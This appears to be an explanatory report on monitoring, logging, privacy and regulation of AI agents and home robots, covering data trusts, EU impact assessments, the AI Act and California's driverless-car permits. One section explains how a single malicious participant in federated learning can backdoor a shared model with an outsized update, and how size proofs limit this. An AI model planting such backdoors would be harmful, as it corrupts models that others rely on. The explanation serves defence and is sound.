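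Monitoring doesn't have to create a lasting record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes an abusive text message without keeping the rest of the chat. This works well for clear rules, such as a spending limit, but the filter can only stop what it recognises at the time. For slower harms, they give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. Any bias might become visible only in the results from many companies, so investigators may need logs that last long after the agent has stopped running.

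Those logs would reveal a lot about people. If agents take over many of a person's activities, Chan and colleagues warn, information about the agents "might be tantamount to" information about their users. The logs of an agent that shops, books appointments and answers email would be close to a diary of its user's life. The agent might even be easier to monitor than the person was, because one company handles all its actions. Chan and colleagues therefore want to limit data collection according to the risk of the activity.

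Logging also misses some of the people it is most needed for. Anyone can run a downloadable agent on their own computer, where no company sees what it does. The firms that rent out computing power might notice a very large operation, but not one agent on a laptop. If all companies had to keep logs, they could therefore end up recording ordinary customers in detail while a careful criminal avoids being logged.

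Privacy researchers would limit the records more strictly. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent keep a record of its actions only as long as the task needs it, unless the user chooses otherwise or the law requires more. In October 2026 the researchers checked the documented settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Only 6 let users refuse to have people review their data, and only 40% of all the settings came with an explanation of the default. The researchers accessed the documents from the US and did not test whether the settings worked.

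The two proposals conflict. If the family's agent deleted its records once the groceries arrived, nobody could discover a year later that it had been favouring its developer's own brands. One compromise is to require companies to keep records of high-risk actions, such as buying medicine, and delete the rest. But somebody would have to decide in advance which actions are high-risk. Buying pasta probably wouldn't be one of them, so the records that could reveal the favouritism would still be deleted.

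Kochar and colleagues also built eight prototypes, which show how much a user's privacy depends on who runs the agent. In one, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites and passed on the user's request for privacy. Publishers that honoured the request stopped logging, but the language model provider's log hardly changed.

Another prototype, a travel-booking agent, limits autonomy without involving a stranger. The user decides which actions the agent may take alone. It must ask before taking any others, and it does nothing if nobody answers. A home robot could similarly ask a resident before picking up a knife. This would not help when the robot needs skilled correction, and a resident who gets thirty requests a day may start approving them without looking.

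### What a developer can't check when the data stay at home

Kochar and colleagues point out that if an agent runs entirely on a user's own device, the user can check that it has deleted the data, whereas with a cloud service the user has to trust the company. Data that stay in the home are also safer from the company's employees, but the developer then has to trust that nothing in them will teach the robot something dangerous.

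In federated learning, where homes send model updates and keep their recordings, one malicious participant can do a lot of damage. Suppose 1,000 homes have equal weight and the model has nearly finished training, so the honest updates average about zero. An attacker can change one of the model's numbers by 0.2 by sending an update of 200, since 200 / 1,000 = 0.2. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2018) showed that an attacker chosen for a single round could make the shared model perform a hidden task with 100% accuracy.

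A server that sees each update can reject one as large as 200, but with secure aggregation it sees only the total. Cryptographic proofs can partly fix this by showing that every hidden update is below a size limit. With a limit of 1, the attacker could move the number by only 0.001 per round. But a proof of size doesn't show whether the recordings behind an update were sensible. A childless couple might in good faith teach their robot to keep knives in the bottom drawer, which would be dangerous in a home with a toddler.

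Faults are also harder to notice. If a robot makes a particular dangerous movement once in 10,000 days of use, one household would see it about once in 27 years and might dismiss it as a freak accident. Across 10,000 robots it would happen about once a day, but only someone who combines reports from many homes could see the pattern.

Misuse is the hardest case, because the person who controls the data may be the one causing harm. If an owner makes a robot follow their partner from room to room, keeping the recordings on the owner's device protects the owner, and the partner may have no way to get evidence.

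### Alarms in place of video

As a compromise, the robot could check its own behaviour and send an alarm only for events such as a collision or a blocked command. The company would then get no video from most homes on a normal day. But even an accurate alarm produces many mistakes in a large fleet. The 10,000 robots are active for 4.8 million minutes a day, so if the software wrongly raises an alarm in one of every 1,000 harmless minutes, it will produce about 4,800 false alarms a day. With 30 seconds of video attached to each, reviewers would watch 40 hours a day. That is a twentieth of the 800 hours, but almost all of it would show people doing nothing wrong.

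Alarms also can't reveal what the software fails to recognise, so somebody has to review minutes that raised no alarm. Suppose reviewers watch 3,000 of these minutes, chosen at random, which is 50 hours of video, and find nothing harmful. By the rule for clean trials, as many as one minute in 1,000 could still contain something harmful, or about 4,800 minutes a day across the fleet. A developer could check this in staged homes or with paid volunteers, although those kitchens may not contain the situations that cause trouble elsewhere.

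### Hiding people from the operator

When an operator has to look in, software can cover each person with a plain shape. The operator can still see where people are, which matters most for avoiding a collision, but can't see a look of pain or tell a child playing on the floor from one who is choking. Prescriptions, voices and the layout of the home stay exposed unless other software removes them.

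Masking people reliably is harder in live video than in a stored recording. The RoboCap software could use later frames to mask faces it had missed, but an operator correcting a robot can't wait for those frames. The masking software should also use a different person detector from the system that stops the arm. If they shared a detector and it mistook a toddler for a cushion, the operator would see the child unmasked and the system wouldn't stop the arm.

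### Deleting recordings quickly

A company that deletes its video after a day has little to lose to a hacker or hand over to a court. The lawyer Kathleen McGee told TechRadar that data people believe are private may be subject to a subpoena or search warrant. But if a robot puts somebody's tablets in the wrong box and nobody notices for three weeks, the video evidence will be gone.

Retention promises often have exceptions, too. Kochar and colleagues found that Google keeps requests to its Gemini API, and the answers, for 55 days to detect abuse. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) write in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep prompts for up to two years if its safety software had flagged them. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. A robot company could face a similar order after an accident.

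### Deciding who may open the records

Chan and colleagues suggest giving each person only the detail and records their job requires. For a home robot, engineers might see only totals, such as how often the filter blocked a command in each model of kitchen robot. A safety reviewer could open a masked clip after an alarm. An investigator who needs to see faces would have to explain why to someone outside the company and get approval for that particular recording.

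This stops casual browsing, but it can't stop an authorised person from misusing a recording or photographing the screen. It can also hide faults that should be investigated. If the totals combine all homes, a fault that affects only wheelchair users may not be noticeable in the average, and nobody will have grounds to ask for the recordings that would reveal it. Engineers can look at smaller groups, but each division makes individual households easier to identify.

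The company should not have sole control over these permissions, because it may want to use the recordings for training or hide the ones that embarrass it. Chan and colleagues mention *data trusts*, in which users or accountable representatives decide how data may be used. A trust could store encrypted logs and release the key only under published rules. Those rules should let an injured guest or a frightened partner request an investigation without the owner's consent. However, storing everyone's logs in one place creates an attractive target for hackers and governments.

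The trust could avoid holding any video. Each evening, the robot would calculate a short code called a *cryptographic hash* from its log and send the trust only that code. Changing one character of the log would produce a different code, so an investigator could later tell whether the company or the owner had altered the copy in the home. The owner could still destroy that copy, and then the code would prove only that a log had existed. The method also can't detect events the robot never recorded. The company writes the software that controls what goes into the log, so the trust would need permission to inspect that software and test it in a staged home, with cameras the company doesn't control.

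## Approving and checking a whole programme

Most of the safeguards described so far work only if the developer chooses them and sticks to them. Public procedures move some of these decisions to people who don't profit from the robot. Europe has procedures for recording people and for testing AI systems around them, and California's permits for driverless cars show how a regulator can give a machine more freedom in stages.

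| Procedure | Who decides | Evidence | What can end the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (EU) | The developer, who must consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains | A written account of the data, the need for them, the risks and the safeguards | The authority can restrict or ban the data collection |
| Regulatory sandbox (EU) | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | An agreed plan, then supervised testing | A serious risk that the developer can't reduce |
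| Real-world test (EU) | The national authority that checks products on the market | A testing plan | A serious incident or a breach of the rules |
| Driverless-car permit (California) | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Test miles, a safety case, and records of collisions and failures | An imminent hazard, misleading safety information, undisclosed functions or an open recall |

### Impact assessments

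The GDPR requires a *data protection impact assessment* before a company uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. European regulators have published nine criteria for recognising such cases, and a project that meets two of them usually needs an assessment. Filming factory workers with head cameras meets at least three, because the recording is systematic, the technology is new and employees are in a weak position to refuse.

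The assessment must describe what the company will collect and why, judge whether the company needs all of it, identify the risks and set out the safeguards. For a tidying robot, judging need should include the tests of how performance changes with the amount of video. If the robot tidies just as well without sound, the company will struggle to justify a microphone. Where appropriate, the company must also seek the views of the people it will record or their representatives.

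The weakness is that the company assesses itself. It has to consult the authority only if it concludes that a high risk remains after the safeguards, which gives it a reason to conclude that none does. If consulted, the authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases. The GDPR doesn't require the company to publish the assessment, but the company could publish most of it to help people trust the programme. The company must review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when it adds a new kind of sensor.

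### Testing under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the July 2026 law that amended the Act. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in a product.

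In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company develops or tests a system under a regulator's supervision, following a plan that both have agreed. Every EU country must have one in operation by 2 August 2027, and the EU's AI Office may open another, with priority for smaller firms. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it still has to pay for any damage it causes. The Act also lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health or transport, a condition that tidying living rooms is unlikely to meet.

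A company can also test outside a sandbox, but it needs a plan that covers the test's aims, methods, places, participants, duration and monitoring, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* explains. The authority has to approve the plan, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. A test can last six months and be extended for another six. Participants must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time and have their data deleted. It's less clear whether these protections cover a visitor who walks through a room where a test is running, because the Act defines the subjects of a test as people who take part in it.

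The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This condition suits loan-screening software better than a robot arm, because the company cannot undo a burn the arm causes.

A household robot may not be able to use this route. The July law leaves AI in machinery to the EU's separate machine-safety rules. *Article 60a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests of some products that have their own safety laws. If household robots belong to that group, a developer could get permission in one country and find no procedure for it in another. The extended testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, so a developer should ask the national authority now.

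### California's permits for driverless cars

California widens permission in three steps. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, and then applies to offer them to the public. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) puts each testing phase at 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission.

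A permit covers only what the company applied for. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must apply again before it adds an area, a type of road or operating hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. For most cars, the new application needs at least 25,000 further test miles. Under a similar rule for home robots, a company with permission for its robots to clear the table would have to apply again before they could bath a child.

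The miles alone prove little. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, 50,000 miles without a serious crash rule out only crash rates above about one in 17,000 miles. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles of driving, so a driverless car would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites research that reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that no other state will require a fixed number of miles. Much therefore depends on the safety case and the DMV's judgement. The department must be satisfied that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk", but the law blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define this term.

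The DMV can also take back part of a permission by reducing a company's fleet, area or hours, or by requiring a test driver in the car again. In May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company recalled its software and paused its freeway rides, but later resumed them. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed stretch of freeway near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports.

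According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo kept its service on ordinary streets and said it was still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. It also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. The restriction removed only the freedom that the evidence had called into question. But the same kind of mistake had recurred within six months of the first incidents, despite the recall.

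Regulators also depend on what companies show them. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, according to Smart Cities Dive. The DMV said that Cruise supplied the full video only 10 days later, after the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise denied withholding anything, KEYT reported. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits but still let it test with a safety driver. In 2024, Cruise admitted to US prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to a federal investigation.

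Self-driving cars in California must now save at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision in a form nobody can overwrite, and companies must keep the data for three years. A home robot could work the same way, constantly recording over its old video and saving only the moments before an accident.

California's rules also protect the privacy of drivers, owners and passengers, but not of the pedestrians whom the cars film. A company that sells a driverless car needs the owner's written approval to collect identifiable data that isn't needed to operate the car safely, and it can't deny someone use of the car for withholding that approval. By contrast, the first buyers of 1X's NEO reportedly had to let employees see inside their homes.

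### Missing rules for robots

Cars keep to roads and already have a regulator. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) examined US, EU and UK rules for AI systems that act in the physical world and found much less regulation of robots that can move around a home. It often isn't clear which authority would be responsible for them. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect existing product laboratories, which test things like materials and locking mechanisms, to judge these systems. There are also few reliable tests of whether a robot behaves safely outside its simulator or resists attempts to make it cause harm.

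The rules for checking a robot after its sale are also vague. The EU's machinery law requires that people can correct a machine "at all times", but doesn't specify whether this means taking control of it or sending a software update. It also requires companies to keep data on safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act sets a minimum of six months. Perlo and colleagues call these requirements contradictory. A company could comply with both by keeping the data for a year, but would then hold information about a household for longer. In public places, people may not be able to tell who controls a robot's recordings or how to opt out.

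Perlo and colleagues want governments to require certification before the public uses such robots, with stricter tests for more dangerous ones. Each robot would come with a description of its training data, test results and intended surroundings. They also recommend more safety research, clearer liability, and plans for workers who lose their jobs to robots. They cite Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes an authorised company legally responsible while a car drives itself, as a model for liability. They would put a "black box" in each robot to record the minutes before an accident. They acknowledge that this creates a privacy problem but don't offer a solution, such as California's short, protected recording.

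In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents violate the AI Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries at launch, fairly stable risks and an obvious division of responsibility between the companies involved. An agent can adapt and move between settings that its developer never tested.

Their example is an office vending machine run by Anthropic's Claude. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. But when the Wall Street Journal tried it, Claude lost more than $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation 5. A certificate based on the first office would have been little use in the second. Similarly, a certificate for a robot that has practised in one company's mock kitchen could be little use elsewhere.

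Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act doesn't deal adequately with agents that carry personal information from one part of someone's life to another. Enforcement is difficult too, because national authorities and the AI Office share the work, governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise, and companies help write the standards they have to meet. More frequent inspections would help only if inspectors could see which version of the policy each robot was running.

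### The cost of asking permission

Approval rules can also keep useful machines away from people who need them. Until April 2026, California barred driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds from its roads, while companies made considerable progress in Texas, according to Sidley. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, delaying them leaves people in more dangerous cars. A robot that helps somebody with limited movement live at home could have similar benefits, but a regulator may overlook them because accident reports don't cover the harm people suffer from not having such a robot.

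Large firms can absorb the costs more easily than small ones. At an average of 25 mph, 50,000 test miles take 2,000 hours. At the $180 an hour given earlier for collecting real driving data, one phase costs about $360,000. A cost of that size adds $36 to the price of each robot if a company sells 10,000, but $3,600 if it sells 100. Perlo and colleagues add that strict product liability could deter companies from making beneficial robots, and accept that customers may sometimes reward safety without new regulation.

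These are good reasons to match the evidence required to the danger. California already does this by requiring only 10,000 miles per phase for slow vehicles. A robot that picks up cushions at walking pace shouldn't need the same tests as one that carries knives. The EU's priority places for small firms also help with the expense. But a small company can film as many families as a large one, so its size is a poor reason to relax the rules on recording.

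### Data trusts and cooperatives

Regulators usually check a programme at intervals. A data trust, like the one suggested earlier for robots' logs, can control access to recordings for as long as they exist. In a *data cooperative*, the people the data is about own the organisation and vote on its rules.

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded by researchers in 2015, lets people store health data and choose which research projects may use them. UK Biobank, a charity with health data from about 500,000 volunteers, plays a similar role to a trust. Researchers must apply for access and state their purpose. In 2023 the Observer reported that insurance companies had gained access despite an earlier assurance that they wouldn't. UK Biobank defended the access as health research of the kind volunteers had agreed to. A trust for robot footage should therefore define the permitted uses and buyers narrowly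 enough to prevent this kind of dispute.

Such a body could license video for teaching robots to tidy and refuse to let anyone use it to rate workers. It could also negotiate pay for all its contributors, which might have helped the Bengaluru market workers whose hourly rate soon fell. However, guests and other bystanders wouldn't be members, and the members can't consent on their behalf. A trust whose only income comes from selling access may also rarely refuse a buyer. A fixed fee from the developer, payable whether or not the trustees approve a request, would reduce the pressure to approve.

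### Three plans for a tidying robot

Suppose a company has a year to train a robot to tidy kitchens and living rooms. It could rely mostly on recordings from homes, on simulation with a small set of recordings from volunteers, or on practice by robots in customers' homes. All the figures below are assumptions or simple calculations from them.

| | Mostly recorded homes | Mostly simulation | Mostly practice in customers' homes |
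|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed set-up | 2,000 homes film 10 hours each | 200 volunteers film 2.5 hours each, and robots practise in an empty mock home | 1,000 robots work 2 hours a day for 300 days |
| Hours of people recorded | 20,000 | 500 | 120,000, if people are in view 20% of the time |
| Bystanders exposed | 2,000, at one per home | 10, if one slips into view in every 20th home | 11,500, at 1.5 other residents and 10 visitors per home |
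| Raw video kept after 30 days | 20,000 hours | None | 12,000 hours, if the company keeps 2% |
| Hours of unsupervised action | None | 3,000, all in the mock home | 594,000, if operators watch 1% of the time |
| Expected gaps in skill | How hard to grip, and how to recover from its own mistakes | Clothes and other soft objects, clutter, unusual rooms | Rare dangers, and chores too risky to learn by trial and error |

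The table covers only training. All three robots would still need supervised trials in homes before anyone sold them.

The third plan, practice in customers' homes, records people for six times as many hours as the plan that sets out to film them. The two would be about equal if people were in view in the homes only 3% of the time, which might be possible if the robots worked while everyone was out. The third plan also involves by far the most unsupervised action. If the robots did something that could injure a person once every 100,000 hours, the company should expect about six such events during the year. To show beforehand that the rate was no higher, it would need 300,000 hours without such an event, half the length of the whole programme, so the customers would in effect be taking part in the safety test.

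The recorded-homes plan avoids those accidents during training, but the company has to protect 20,000 hours of recordings of family life. Its advantage over simulation is likely to be greatest in unfamiliar rooms. In the simulated tests by Ma, Li and colleagues described earlier, success with new backgrounds rose with the amount of human video, and the trend suggests a success rate roughly 14 percentage points higher with 20,000 hours than with 500. A real tidying robot might gain more or less.

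The company should start with simulation, because it can add recordings later but can't undo 20,000 hours of filming or an injury. Supervised trials in volunteers' homes would then show what the robot lacks. If the robot gets confused in unfamiliar rooms, the company can scan more homes while they are empty. If the robot drops laundry, it can practise with real clothes in the mock home. Filming more people makes sense only for failures that remain after this. If the robot still can't fold a fitted sheet, the company could sell the robot without that skill.

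The choice of plan also determines how much approval the company needs. In Europe, all three plans would probably need an impact assessment, but the assessment for 200 volunteers would be much simpler. Practice in customers' homes might also need permission for real-world testing, and a cautious regulator could require a separate application for each new chore, as California does for new roads.

### Signs that a programme has left its limits

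A company may follow its approved plan at first, then drift from it through changes that each seem small. An outside checker can detect this by comparing a few records every month.

| Sign | What to compare |
|---|---|
| New uses for old footage | The current projects and buyers with the purposes in the impact assessment |
| Longer retention | The date of the oldest video with the promised deletion date |
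| Fewer human checks without new evidence | Operator hours per 1,000 robot hours with the latest safety tests |
| Wider use without approval | The chores, rooms and hours in the robots' logs with those in the permit |
| Bad news from outside | Accidents that customers or police report with those in the company's own log |

Some of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A court may have ordered the company to keep a video, or a better robot may need fewer operators. The company should be able to produce the order or the test results within a few days. If it can't, it should go back to the old deletion date or number of operators while it looks for them. An order or test result dated after the change is a bad sign.

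Consent rates near 100% among employees need more care, because their meaning depends on the size of the workplace. If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, all 12 people in a small workshop will agree more than half the time, but the chance that all 500 workers in a factory will agree is less than one in 100 billion. The 5% is an assumption, but even at 1% the chance for the factory is less than one in 100. A company that gets 500 signatures out of 500 should stop recording there until someone from outside has asked the workers in private what they thought would happen if they said no.
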